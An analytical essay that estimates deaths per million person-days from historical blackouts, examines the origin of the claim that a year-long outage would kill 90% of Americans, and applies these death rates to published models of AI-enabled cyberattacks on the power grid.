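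Iraq in 1991 is the only case here in which a whole country's water and sewage systems failed for months. Its overall death rate was not clearly higher than in the other blackouts. The 5,000 to 25,000 child deaths suggested earlier, divided by nearly 3 billion person-days, give 2 to 8 deaths per million person-days, and the survey's original 46,900 deaths give 16. But these figures count only children under five, who were less than a fifth of the population. Per million child-days without power, 5,000 to 25,000 deaths is about 9 to 46. Hardly any of the excess deaths in the other blackouts seem to have been young children, so a failure of the water supply adds child deaths that are not reflected in the other rates.

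Sanctions and the uprisings make the Iraqi rate too high as an estimate of deaths caused by losing power, while rationing makes it too low. No one knows which error is larger.

### Weather, age and the choice of blackouts

Bad weather makes losing power more dangerous, partly because of what people do to stay warm. In the University of Houston survey, 26% of the people who stayed in a home without power heated it with a gas oven or cooktop, 8% used a grill or smoker indoors, and 5% used an outdoor propane heater indoors. Far fewer people would take these risks on a mild evening in April.

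Counts of heat deaths after a storm usually include some people who would have died even with the power on. In June 2012, thunderstorms cut power across the midwestern and eastern United States, and temperatures above 100°F (37.8°C) followed. *Heat-Related Deaths After an Extreme Heat Event* (Fowler, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) describes 32 heat deaths in four states over the next two weeks. Most of the victims had been exposed to the heat at home, and their median age was 65. Some would probably have survived with working air conditioning, but others may have had no air conditioner or died after their power returned, so dividing the 32 deaths by the person-days without power would not show how many deaths the outage caused per person-day.

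Studies that compare people with and without power in the same storm handle this problem much better, but most can't be used to calculate deaths per person-day without power. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found 11% more deaths over three days in the districts near Tokyo that lost power. Average temperatures on the day the typhoon struck were almost the same in the affected districts (28.3°C) and the unaffected ones (28.6°C). But many households in the affected districts kept their power, so the effect on those who lost it must have been larger than 11%. Skarha and colleagues know which Florida nursing homes lost power, but they grouped outages of all lengths together.

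The nursing home studies show how much the death rate depends on who loses power. In the Texas homes that Downer and colleagues studied, the difference in mortality was about 40 extra deaths among 8,521 residents. Even if every affected home had been without power or water for a full week, that would be about 670 deaths per million person-days, 30 times the rate for Texas as a whole. Most of the homes probably had shorter outages, which would make the rate higher. The margin of error is wide, but a blackout in a region with many very old people would clearly be deadlier than one of the same size among young families.

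The choice of blackouts probably makes the range of 5 to 20 too high. Researchers tend to study a blackout when people have visibly died in it, and journals may be less interested in one that killed nobody. In 2012, a grid failure in India cut power to regions with about 620 million people. At New York's rate, a day without power would kill nearly 7,000 of them, but nobody seems to have estimated the excess deaths. The true number may have been much lower, since power returned to many areas within hours and many homes had no electricity in the first place. The range also leaves out many long blackouts. Johansmeyer cites a study that found 34 major blackouts lasting more than 100 hours between 1965 and 2015, and none of them is among the four with a rate.

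Some null results have been published, usually alongside a more striking finding. Portugal's six excess deaths, reported in the same paper as the Spanish result, give a rate of 1.4, with an interval from about −15 to 17. BuzzFeed News found no clear excess of deaths in Texas after Hurricane Harvey in 2017. In New York, the smaller local outages in warm weather had no clear effect on deaths. Each of these events was too small for the method to detect a rate between 5 and 20, so all three results are as compatible with a rate in that range as with one near zero.

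### How an attack could differ from an accident

A cyberattack would leave roads open and houses standing. Ambulances, fuel lorries and repair crews could move about as they did in New York and Iberia, unlike in Puerto Rico or in Texas, where roads were icy. In this respect, the death rates from Texas and Puerto Rico are too high for a cyberattack in ordinary weather. A physical attack would also spare most roads and homes, but repairs might take longer.

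The lack of warning, by contrast, would raise the death rate. Before the Texas storm, 61% of residents bought extra food, 58% bought bottled water and 43% stored tap water, according to the University of Houston. Hardly anyone would do this before a surprise attack. The New York and Iberian blackouts were also surprises, so their rates already include the effect of being unprepared for a day, but not for four or five days.

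The area of a blackout matters because people without power depend on people who have it. When Texans lost power and heat, 18% left home. Of those who left, 44% went to a nearby relative's home, the most common destination, and only 3% went out of state. They could do this because nearly a third of residents never lost power and others got it back sooner. In a blackout that covered everywhere within a day's drive, most of these people would have had nowhere better to go, and neighbouring states would have had no spare generators or repair crews to send.

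The Iberian blackout was that wide, and its death rate per person-day without power was among the lowest. This is only mildly reassuring, because power came back within about ten hours, before most people would have needed to stay with relatives or get a generator from another country.

Attackers can also strike again while engineers are restoring power, as Russia has done in Ukraine with missiles and drones. Each new outage uses up fuel and batteries and tires the people caring for patients at home. The gaps between outages help only if they are long enough for people to rest and restock, and if supplies still arrive.

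An attack that cut power for less than a day in spring would probably have a death rate near or below the bottom of the 5 to 20 range. One that cut power across a large region for a week during a freeze or a heatwave could exceed 20. No blackout with a measured death toll combines those conditions, so how far above 20 the rate could go is a guess.

### Johansmeyer's argument from hurricanes

Johansmeyer, who has worked in the insurance industry, uses earlier blackouts to argue that people fear cyberattacks on the grid too much. When he presented evidence that past cyberattacks had done little damage, people asked him about riots. He therefore treats civil unrest as the sign of a severe blackout and looks for it in blackouts much larger than any that a cyberattack has caused.

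The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut power to 230,000 people for one to six hours. The 2003 blackout in North America cut power to 50 million people without causing unrest. In 2021, Hurricane Ida left more than a million households in Louisiana without power for over a week, in late summer heat and during a pandemic, again without unrest. New York had riots during its 1977 blackout, but Johansmeyer regards this as an exception that grew out of existing grievances. He has found only 22 cases of unrest after disasters worldwide since 1970, though other researchers have counted 176 and 225. He argues that a cyberattack is very unlikely to cause social collapse, because even hurricanes do not and engineers can usually reverse the damage from a cyberattack quickly.

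This is a convincing case against expecting riots, but riots are a poor measure of how many people die. New Yorkers held street parties during the August 2003 blackout, which killed about 90 people in the city. If the households in Louisiana had 2.5 members each and were without power for a week, the total would be 17.5 million person-days. At 5 to 20 deaths per million person-days, roughly 90 to 350 people would die, even with no unrest. Johansmeyer mentions that the authorities attributed more than 80 deaths to Ida, including some from heat exhaustion, but his conclusions do not depend on them.

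The small toll of past cyberattacks is also weak evidence about the death rate in a larger one, because the attacks were small and short. Even if all 230,000 Ukrainians who lost power had been without it for six hours, that would be 57,500 person-days, and the expected number of deaths would be about one or fewer. The attack could have been as deadly per person-day as the New York blackout without anyone noticing.

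Johansmeyer also compares economic losses. Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge put the cost of their scenario, in which 93 million people lose power, at $243 billion or more. The 2003 blackout cost under $10 billion, and Johansmeyer finds it hard to see how nearly twice as many people could lose more than 24 times as much. This comparison ignores how long the power is out. At the risk assessment's cost of $114.39 per person per day, 93 million people would lose $243 billion in about 23 days. If indirect costs were five times as large as direct ones, as one analysis found for New York in 1977, they would lose that much in less than four days. But Johansmeyer cites an estimate that unrest caused up to 80% of the damage in 1977, so that ratio is unreliable if riots are unlikely, as he believes. His doubts about the $243 billion are reasonable, but the number of people affected isn't enough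 to show whether the figure is too high.

His best point is that a cyberattack causes few person-days without power, and so few deaths, if engineers can undo it within hours. He describes an attempted attack on Ukraine in April 2022 that could have cut power to 2 million people, and doubts the outage would have lasted a week. An outage of that size would be expected to kill 10 to 40 people if it lasted a day, which is serious but far from mass death, and 70 to 280 if it lasted a week.

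Quick recovery is not guaranteed. In the same example, the 2022 attackers tried to make power harder to restore, and they failed because defenders stopped the attack, not because it proved easy to reverse. The list of incidents that Johansmeyer reviewed ends in 2023, so it is not evidence of what attackers could do with the much more capable AI systems of late 2026.

Johansmeyer recommends giving fast recovery as much priority as prevention, and the death rates support this. In a blackout affecting 10 million people, restoring power one day sooner would prevent roughly 50 to 200 deaths, with or without rioting.

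## The claim that a year without power would kill most Americans

The blackouts compared so far killed fewer than one in a thousand of the people who lost power, according to the best estimates. An often repeated claim is that a year-long blackout across the United States would kill up to 90% of the population, or about 300 million people. The claim comes from a debate about electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground, which can damage electronics over a wide area. Congress set up a commission to study the threat, and the commission first reported in 2004.

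### From a novel to an official-sounding estimate

The earliest clear statement of the 90% figure seems to come from a House hearing on 10 July 2008. Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman who had campaigned on the issue for years, told the commission's chairman, William Graham, about an unpublished novel called *One Second After*, in which an EMP attack shuts down the country's infrastructure. Within a year, 90% of Americans in the novel are dead, and only 25,000 people are alive in New York City.

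Bartlett said he understood this to be a realistic assessment. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range" (House Committee on Armed Services, transcript of *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack*, 2009). He added that nobody had experienced losing the infrastructure of a country of 300 million people, most of whom do not provide their own food. Ten per cent would be 30 million people, and he thought that was probably about how many could survive in a basically rural economy. He gave no other reasoning in that answer.

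The idea behind the figure goes back at least to a 2004 hearing, where Bartlett recalled a conversation with Lowell Wood, a physicist who sat on the commission. Wood had compared an EMP attack to a time machine that would send the country back a century. Bartlett objected that the technology of a century ago could not support today's population. In Bartlett's account, Wood answered, "The population will shrink until it can be supported by the technology" (House Committee on Armed Services, *The Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the U.S*, 2005).

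At a 1999 field hearing where Wood also testified, Gordon Soper, another future commissioner, was much more cautious. He said that the consequences of exposing a whole continent's electronics were "simply not calculable to any degree of certainty" (House Committee on Small Business' *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (1999)). The transcript is also a reason to treat Bartlett's recollections with care. In it, Bartlett quoted the Russian politician Vladimir Lukin, whom he had met five weeks earlier, as saying that an EMP attack would shut the country down for "a month or two". By 2004, Bartlett remembered Lukin saying six months.

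Later witnesses dropped Graham's hedges. Peter Vincent Pry, a former member of the commission's staff, told a House subcommittee in 2014 that an EMP catastrophe could kill nine in ten Americans (Pry 2014, *Electromagnetic Pulse*). Later that year, he and James Woolsey, a former CIA director, wrote in a newspaper article that the commission had "estimated" the 90% figure (Physics Today, *Could an electric armageddon bring civilization to a cold, dark halt?*). Woolsey (2015) again attributed the figure to the commission in Senate testimony that July.

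The best-known passages in the commission's own reports are vaguer. The commission wrote in 2008 that "many people will die" and warned in 2017 of the "death of a large fraction of the American people", according to the Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns ‘blackout’ of electricity, food, water*. Defenders of the figure can argue that commissioners' testimony counts as part of the commission's findings. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* takes this view and gives a range from two thirds to 90%.

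Townhall (2025) quoted William Forstchen, who wrote the novel *One Second After*, as an authority on EMP. He said that most Americans would die within a year. Graham gave his answer in response to the plot of that novel, so Forstchen and the commission are not two independent sources, though readers could easily take them for that.

In their 2019 review, *An assessment of threats to the American power grid*, Weiss and Weiss looked for the origin of the claim but found no published model behind it and no primary source they could validate. They cite Graham's 2004 testimony, which gave no death toll, but not his 2008 exchange with Bartlett.

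### Subtracting a historical population

The only visible calculation is a subtraction:

deaths = present population − population that could live without electricity.

The answer depends on which historical population one picks. The table applies four choices to a present population of 330 million.

| Comparison | Population | Implied deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Graham's rural economy | 30 million | 91% |
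| 1882, when New York's first electric grid opened | 50 million | 85% |
| The 1800s, as the commission described them in 2017 | under 60 million | at least 82% |
| 1900, about a century before Wood's remark | 76 million | 77% |

The country could have fed more people at the time than any of these numbers. In 1882 the United States was still settling farmland and its population was growing fast. By 1930 it had 123 million people, although most of its farms still had no electricity.

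The subtraction could also underestimate deaths. In other testimony quoted by Weiss and Weiss, Wood pointed out that the horses and mules that pulled farm equipment in the 1880s are gone. Few Americans now have the tools or skills to farm without machines, so the population might fall below its historical level before anyone could rebuild the old economy. The method therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on deaths.

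The commission also had no better method. Graham told the 2004 hearing that the United States could not model how its power, fuel, transport and communications systems interact.

### Food, water, medicine and disorder

The argument that most Americans would die starts with food. In 2008, Bartlett asked whether the average city had a three-day supply of food, and Graham thought the commission had estimated about that much. Weiss and Weiss add that regional warehouses typically hold 30 days of perishable food, most of which would spoil without refrigeration. Farms need electricity for irrigation pumps and fuel for tractors. Fewer than 2% of Americans live on farms, compared with nearly 40% in 1900. Wood warned that if electricity and fuel were both unavailable for long enough, the country would miss a harvest and starve the following winter.

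These dependencies are real, but a three-day supply leads to starvation only if almost nothing arrives afterwards. Suppose everyone lived on 2,000 kilocalories a day of dry grain, or about 0.57 kg:

330 million people × 0.57 kg ≈ 190,000 tonnes a day.

That is roughly 9,500 lorry loads of 20 tonnes each. A year's supply would be about 70 million tonnes, and the American maize harvest is several times that, though most of it normally feeds animals or becomes fuel. These figures understate the difficulty of getting grain from depots to households, and a blackout just before harvest would be worse than one just after. Still, the country would probably have enough calories for months. Starvation on the claimed scale would happen only if the authorities could not find fuel and drivers for those journeys, and nobody has published an analysis showing that they could not.

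The 90% figure is a poor guide to the effects of a cyberattack on the grid, because such an attack would leave lorries, tractors and generators intact. In the scenario Bartlett described, people could travel only on foot unless they owned an old car, and Graham said the commission's test data supported this description. Weiss and Weiss report that the tests caused only minor damage to cars, though at a lower field strength than the one Bartlett had in mind. Graham also named a widespread cyberattack as a threat that could have catastrophic consequences, but he gave no death toll for it.

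Water is more urgent, since people die after three or four days without it. Good evidence, above all from Iraq in 1991, shows that water supplies fail when pumps lose power and that disease can follow. But most Iraqis still found something to drink, as did households in Puerto Rico that went without piped water for weeks. Thirst would cause mass death only if people could not reach rivers, wells or tankers. Contaminated water is a more plausible cause, but that depends on how long chlorine and fuel for boiling remain scarce.

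The evidence is strongest for deaths from interrupted medical treatment, but these would amount to far less than 90% of Americans. Roughly half a million Americans are on dialysis and about two million have type 1 diabetes, together less than 1% of the population. Many of them would die in a year without treatment. Including people who need oxygen, heart drugs or antibiotics would raise the total considerably, perhaps by several times, but it would still be far below 90%.

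Disorder has the least evidence behind it. Johansmeyer found that riots are rare after blackouts and other disasters, but no blackout he considered left a large, modern population hungry for months. People might cooperate at first and fight over food later. Iraq had violent uprisings in 1991, but they had political causes and followed a lost war.

### Help from abroad and partial repairs

In October 2017, three weeks after Hurricane Maria, Pry told a congressional hearing that Puerto Rico showed what an EMP attack would do. He then asked his audience to imagine that the United States could not help the island for a year, Courthouse News reports. His point about outside help is a fair reason not to apply Puerto Rico's death rate to the whole country, because no neighbour could help the United States as easily as the mainland could help an island of 3.3 million people.

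However, less help is very different from none, and other countries would still have ships, grain, generators and spare parts. Wood himself told the 1999 hearing about 1970s studies of recovery after a nuclear war. In those studies, the United States remained at an early 20th-century level until electrical equipment began to arrive from abroad.

The assumption that power would stay off for a year rests mainly on the time needed to replace large transformers, which manufacturers build to order. Weiss and Weiss say delivery takes 12 to 24 months for American-made units and nearly three years for imports. Studies of how many transformers an EMP attack would destroy have reached results that Weiss and Weiss call incompatible. A 1991 study found there would be little damage, a 2010 study predicted that the entire grid would collapse, and a 2017 study funded by the electricity industry concluded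 that only a few scattered transformers would be lost. Weiss and Weiss note that critics accuse the 1991 and 2017 studies of understating the threat.

Government experts also disagreed about recovery. At a 2005 Senate hearing, Senator Jon Kyl called the likely death toll "almost unthinkable" but gave no number. Peter Fonash of the Department of Homeland Security told the same hearing that telephone networks would suffer serious disruption but that they "will be rapidly restored" (Senate Committee on the Judiciary, *Terrorism and the EMP Threat to Homeland Security*, 2005).

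A severe shortage of transformers would not necessarily leave everyone without electricity for a year. Within six months of the 1991 war, Iraq's engineers had restored enough supply to meet about two thirds of peak demand, despite the embargo. The American grid is far larger and more complicated, so its recovery could be slower. But if engineers restored even a tenth of the supply and sent it first to water pumps, refineries and food depots, they would remove several causes of death.

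### Official and insurance estimates

If "thousands" means up to 3,000, the National Academies' figure of "hundreds or even thousands of deaths" is at least 100,000 times smaller than 90% of the population. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the Academies considered a long blackout in extreme heat or cold, while the 90% figure is for a national failure of food and water that lasts a year.

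In 2015, Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge published a scenario in which 93 million people lose power. They predicted "a rise in mortality rates" but gave no death toll. An insurer mainly needs to know what it would have to pay, so the missing death toll is weak evidence of whether they expected many deaths.

An extreme solar storm can damage transformers much as an EMP attack can. According to Weiss and Weiss, a 2013 report for the insurer Lloyd's estimated that such a storm would put 20 to 40 million Americans at risk of outages lasting up to one or two years. In that scenario, roughly nine in ten Americans would keep their power and could send food and generators to the others or take them in. In a simulation presented at a National Academies workshop in 2008, 130 million people lost power, and the Academies put full recovery at four to ten years. NERC, the grid's reliability regulator,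 disputed such forecasts and expected only temporary instability, but its report was not peer reviewed and did not use a model tested against past storms.

The most relevant official study is *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* (2018), by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president. It examined an outage "beyond modern experience", possibly caused by a cyberattack. According to Skinner's (2026) summary in Newsweek, *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, even a hospital given priority for electricity might be unable to open if its water and sewage services were still down. To estimate deaths over a year, one would need to know how services depend on each other and how long each could run without power, and the council acknowledged that both are poorly understood.

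### The renewed debate of 2026

On 18 August 2026, The New York Times published *The Blackout That Could Devastate America*, an article about a coordinated attack that leaves the country without power for 18 months or more. *Are You Afraid of the Dark?* (Dissent in Bloom, 2026), a newsletter post, criticised the article for giving too much detail about how to carry out such an attack, and argued that fear of blackouts benefits the AI industry. *An 18-Month Blackout and Other Horrors* (Shonkwiler, 2026) traced the warning of an 18-month blackout to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in 2013. That warning is about how long the power would be off after a physical attack, and does not support any particular death toll.

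The subject came up again in November, after a run of failures at Microsoft, banks and the Federal Aviation Administration. Officials said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or malicious. Emerson Brooking, a security expert, told Newsweek that AI tools let more people than ever find and exploit weaknesses, potentially in hundreds of targets at once. William Banks, a law professor at Syracuse University, expected a successful attack on part of the grid to leave customers without power for "days or weeks".

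Whether the blackout would last weeks or 18 months matters more than any other disagreement in this debate. Most households and hospitals could get through a week or two with stored supplies and some outside help. Over 18 months, survival would depend on whether people could restore production and transport.

### Why the lack of a precedent settles nothing

No modern country has lost all its electricity for a year, but supporters of the 90% claim can reasonably say that this does not show such a blackout would be harmless. In every measured blackout, power or outside help arrived before most people ran out of food. Deaths could rise slowly while supplies last and then very quickly once they are gone, and data from shorter blackouts would not show that change.

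Extrapolating from measured deaths cannot refute the claim, because the measured rates come from places that received help. At those rates, 5 to 20 deaths per million person-days, a year without power for 330 million people would kill about 0.6 to 2.4 million, less than 1% of the population. A total, year-long collapse could kill many more.

The lack of a precedent does not support the 90% figure either. The nearest case is Iraq in 1991, which lost most of its electricity and much of its clean water. Even Daponte's estimate of 111,000 deaths there, which is probably too high, was only 0.6% of the population. Iraq's power partly returned and its people still had some food, so we cannot infer from this case what a complete collapse would do.

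A year with no power, no fuel deliveries and no foreign help could plausibly kill many millions of Americans. But the 90% figure is a guess at the outcome if every attempt to adapt or repair fails. Researchers could test parts of it, for example by measuring how long fuel depots on backup power could supply food lorries, or how much of a city's water system could run on generators.

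## Two models of AI-enabled grid attacks, and the deaths they imply

Researchers studying what AI could add to cyberattacks have modelled blackouts much smaller than a year-long national collapse. GovAI published one model in July 2026, and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published two in December 2025. Both groups measured the harm in dollars, but they described the blackouts in enough detail to estimate deaths using the death rates recorded in past blackouts.

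### GovAI's $100 billion attack

Van der Merwe estimated for GovAI that an attack causing $100 billion of damage would have to cut off about 100 million people for roughly a week. GovAI's summary gives this result without the calculation behind it, but the implied cost is

$100 billion ÷ (100 million people × 7 days) ≈ $143 per person-day.

This is similar to other estimates. The US government's 2015 risk assessment used $114.39. At that rate, the same damage would take nearly nine days. The 2003 blackout cost less than $10 billion and cut off about 50 million people for up to about a day, which suggests a cost of around $200 or less.

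The Lloyd's scenario of 2015 has a much higher cost per person-day. If its 93 million people were without power for four days on average, the $243 billion of damage comes to about $650 per person-day. Lloyd's included wider losses, such as the fall in trade when ports shut down, according to Fortune (2015). At that rate, an attack could do $100 billion of damage by cutting off only 22 million people for a week. The size of the blackout needed to do that much damage therefore depends heavily on which losses one counts.

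Van der Merwe examined two ways of causing such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could set off a cascading failure and then keep the power from coming back. He found that the main constraint is operational capacity, meaning the ability to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. He found no single technical obstacle that AI would need to remove.

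He concluded that the $100 billion scenario is a poor basis for requiring costly safeguards designed specifically against it. An AI system that let low-skilled attackers do this much damage would probably pose more serious risks in other areas first. The most capable states may already be able to do it without AI, so it is unclear how making it easier for them would change the risk. Attacks causing $10 billion of damage look considerably easier, and he suggests they may be a better basis for deciding when an AI system needs stronger safeguards.

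GovAI's summary gives no death toll for either size of attack. Counting deaths would probably strengthen the argument about other areas, since an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than a week without power. It would also make the $10 billion attack look more serious than the dollar figure suggests. At $143 per person-day, that attack would cause about 70 million person-days without power, equivalent to 10 million people losing power for a week. At the working range of 5 to 20 deaths per million person-days, 350 to 1,400 people would die.

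### SaferAI's two infrastructure models

SaferAI's approach starts with the attackers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack, each with the same four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

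Their worked example is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Without AI, they assume 10 criminal groups that each attack 200 small companies a year, succeed 6.4% of the time and cause about $0.8 million of damage per success:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

Two of the nine models describe sabotage of an American electricity company by a leading state hacking unit. In the smaller attack, a regional company has about 500,000 customers, and tens of thousands of them lose power for several hours to several days. In the larger attack, the company serves 7 to 9 million customers in several states, and about 1 million lose power.

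For each model, Murray and colleagues first estimated the four factors in a world without useful AI, using past attacks and a review by a cybersecurity expert. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had AI that could solve progressively harder tasks from two hacking benchmarks (standard sets of test problems).

Human experts made this second set of estimates only for ransomware attacks on small companies. Nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess and a plausible range for every factor, discussed the results with the others in a workshop, and then revised their figures.

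For the other eight models, including the two for infrastructure, Murray and colleagues prompted the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Human experts also predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The two groups therefore differed most on the kind of estimate that matters most for a death toll, the harm done by a successful attack. Nobody knows whether the gap would be similar for power grids, or which group is more accurate.

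The infrastructure results are also out of date. In the larger model, the simulated experts judged that 2025 AI could not meaningfully help with sophisticated attacks, but that a system able to solve every benchmark task probably could. Much more capable AI has appeared since. The estimates also leave out any improvement in defences, which would lower the risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

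They acknowledge that attacks on infrastructure can kill people, but count only economic harm so that all nine models use the same unit. The structure would work equally well for deaths, with only the last factor changing from damage to deaths per successful attack.

### From customers and dollars to deaths

GovAI's blackout comes to 700 million person-days, about twice the total for Iberia, New York, Texas and Puerto Rico combined. Applying the working range gives

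700 million person-days × 5 to 20 deaths per million ≈ 3,500 to 14,000 deaths.

About 17,500 of those 100 million people would die in an ordinary week, so deaths would rise by 20% to 80%. This increase is large but proportionally similar to those in past blackouts. Deaths rose by 28% over the two calendar days of the New York blackout, even though the city had power for the first 16 hours of that period.

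SaferAI's larger model needs one more step, because a customer is a metered account and usually covers a whole household. With 2.5 people per customer, an outage of one day gives

1 million customers × 2.5 people × 1 day = 2.5 million person-days,

and so about 13 to 50 deaths. In the smaller model, if 50,000 customers lost power for two days, the total would be 250,000 person-days and one to five deaths.

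The one-day duration is an assumption, because Murray and colleagues don't say how long the larger attack lasts. They write that the attackers want to cause billions of dollars in direct losses. At GovAI's $143 per person-day, an outage of this size costs about $360 million a day, so $2 billion of damage would take between five and six days and would kill about 70 to 280 people. At the Lloyd's cost of $650 per person-day, the damage would reach $2 billion in a little over a day. The death toll could therefore be in the tens or in the hundreds under the same description.

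The table applies the rate from each measured blackout to both scenarios, with the statistical interval for that rate in brackets.

| Source of the rate | Deaths per million person-days | 100 million people for a week | 1 million customers for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, months after a hurricane | 5 (4–6) | 3,500 (2,800–4,200) | 13 (10–15) |
| Spain and Portugal, mild spring | 8 (1–14) | 5,600 (700–9,800) | 20 (3–35) |
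| New York, hot summer | 11 (6–17) | 7,700 (4,200–11,900) | 28 (15–43) |
| Texas, hard freeze | 22 (13–30) | 15,400 (9,100–21,000) | 55 (33–75) |

An attack during a freeze could kill about three times as many people as one in spring, if the difference between Texas and Iberia is due to the weather. Attackers can choose the season, so an average over the year could understate the toll of a carefully planned attack. However, a freeze as severe as the one in Texas is unlikely to affect all 100 million people, because they are spread over a large area.

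GovAI's figure of "roughly a week" is also uncertain. A blackout affecting 80 to 120 million people for five to nine days would total 400 million to 1.08 billion person-days. At the same death rates, that widens the range to between 2,000 and about 22,000 deaths.

These calculations assume that every day without power is equally dangerous. Suppose instead that the rate is 10 per million person-days for the first three days and 30 for the next four, because hospitals and water companies run out of fuel. The toll would then be

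100 million people × (3 × 10 + 4 × 30) deaths per million = 15,000 deaths.

If the rate fell to 5 after the third day, as people found generators or somewhere else to stay, the toll would be 5,000. No measured blackout affected close to 100 million people for a week, so nobody can say which pattern is more likely.

The smaller tolls might be hard to confirm afterwards. About 60 people die on an ordinary day in a population of 2.5 million, and chance alone can move that number by about 15 either way. An outage that killed 13 people might not show up in the statistics, even though some AI laws use death thresholds of the same order.

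The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, warns in its newsletter *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* that AI able to attack critical infrastructure by itself could cause societal harm "comparable with nuclear weapons". The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed roughly 100,000 people, several times the highest estimate here for GovAI's blackout. The comparison may still hold for repeated attacks, or for attacks on water, hospitals and power together, but those would be longer or broader disasters than either model describes.

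### What the deaths would add to the damage

Economists put deaths and dollars on the same scale with a value per statistical life, which comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Assume that value, which is similar to those US regulators use. The deaths in GovAI's blackout would then add

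3,500 to 14,000 deaths × $13 million ≈ $46 billion to $182 billion

to the $100 billion of economic damage. They would make up between about a third and two thirds of the total harm. At 11 deaths per million person-days, the rate in New York, the two parts are equal.

The result depends strongly on how one values the lives of old people, who account for most deaths in blackouts. If $13 million is the value of about 40 years of life, each year is worth $325,000. Victims who lost 10 years would each count for $3.25 million, and the deaths would add only between $11 billion and $46 billion. Many people would object to giving an 85-year-old's death a quarter of the weight of a younger person's, and regulators often use a single value for everyone.

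Even with an agreed value, economic damage is a poor guide to deaths. A power cut in a financial district on a mild weekday would cost a great deal but might kill very few people, while one in a poor rural area during a freeze could cost much less and kill many more.

Ordinary outages show the same problem. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimates that major power cuts cost American customers an average of more than $67 billion a year over seven years, and $121 billion in 2024 (*Analysis shows power outages cost US electricity customers billions*). At $143 per person-day, $67 billion would mean that major outages left the average American without power for well over a day a year. That seems too high, so these outages probably cost much more per person-day than GovAI's blackout would. One likely reason is that even a short interruption can stop a factory or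 spoil stock. The United States can therefore lose over $100 billion to power cuts in a year without as many deaths as a single $100 billion blackout would imply.

### How likely is an attack?

All these tolls assume that an attack succeeds. The expected number of deaths also depends on the probability:

expected deaths per year = probability of the attack in a year × deaths if it happens.

If, for illustration, GovAI's blackout had a 1% chance each year, the expected toll would be 35 to 140 deaths a year. At 5%, it would be 175 to 700. The expected economic cost would be $1 billion to $5 billion a year, much less than Americans already lose to ordinary outages. But people may reasonably care more about a single disaster than these averages suggest, especially if it could start a war.

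Lloyd's gave its scenario a benchmark of 1 in 200. If that means a 0.5% chance each year, and the attack left 93 million people without power for four days, the expected toll would be about 9 to 37 deaths a year. European insurance rules require companies to hold enough capital to cover a loss expected once in 200 years, so the 1-in-200 figure may reflect this convention more than evidence about hackers.

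The best reason to think such an attack is unlikely is that the states most able to carry it out have much to lose from it. Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command, told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that the United States would respond to an attack, and not only in cyberspace. Van der Merwe thinks the risk of retaliation strongly constrains states that are not in active conflict. In both of SaferAI's infrastructure models, the attackers limit the damage to avoid retaliation. If real states think the same way, an outage affecting a million customers is more likely than one affecting 100 million people.

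But deterrence has limits. The experts Axios consulted tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, was worried about AI carrying out attacks while other AI detects them and advises the people who decide how to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that stealthier attacks would weaken the threat of retaliation, because the victim might not know whom to blame. Retaliation also matters much less to a state already at war.

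### Outages that hackers have caused

Real attacks fit this pattern of small outages, often during conflicts. The attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016 cut power for hours at most. US Cyber Command was reportedly behind the January 2026 cyberattack on Venezuela's power supply, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*. Chinese hackers have gained access to American energy systems, apparently to prepare for a future conflict, but CSIS reports no outages from this access.

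The four-day shutdown of a British power plant in August 2026 did not affect the wider electricity supply (Sabin, 2026, *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*). In the same month, hackers thought to be linked to Iran targeted water systems in a dozen US states, CBS News reports. They changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil water as a precaution. US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against equipment involved in those attacks. This is direct evidence that attackers use AI against infrastructure, although the disruption was limited.

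A more serious report, Industrial Cyber Brief's *Report claims cyberattack caused blackout across several Israeli cities* (2026), appeared on 28 November. It relays a Times of India story that gives no confirmed attacker or method, so it is too early to count this blackout among those hackers have caused. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March, though a senior energy official said the threat was growing.

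The confirmed outages almost certainly total less than a million person-days. At the measured rates, we would expect them to have caused fewer than 20 deaths in total. Those deaths could easily go unnoticed because they would be spread over several events and countries.

### AI skill against industrial systems in 2026

AI systems have improved quickly at the kind of hacking that could lead to an outage. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that AI could help with many stages of a cyberattack but could not reliably carry out a long sequence of steps without humans. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*.

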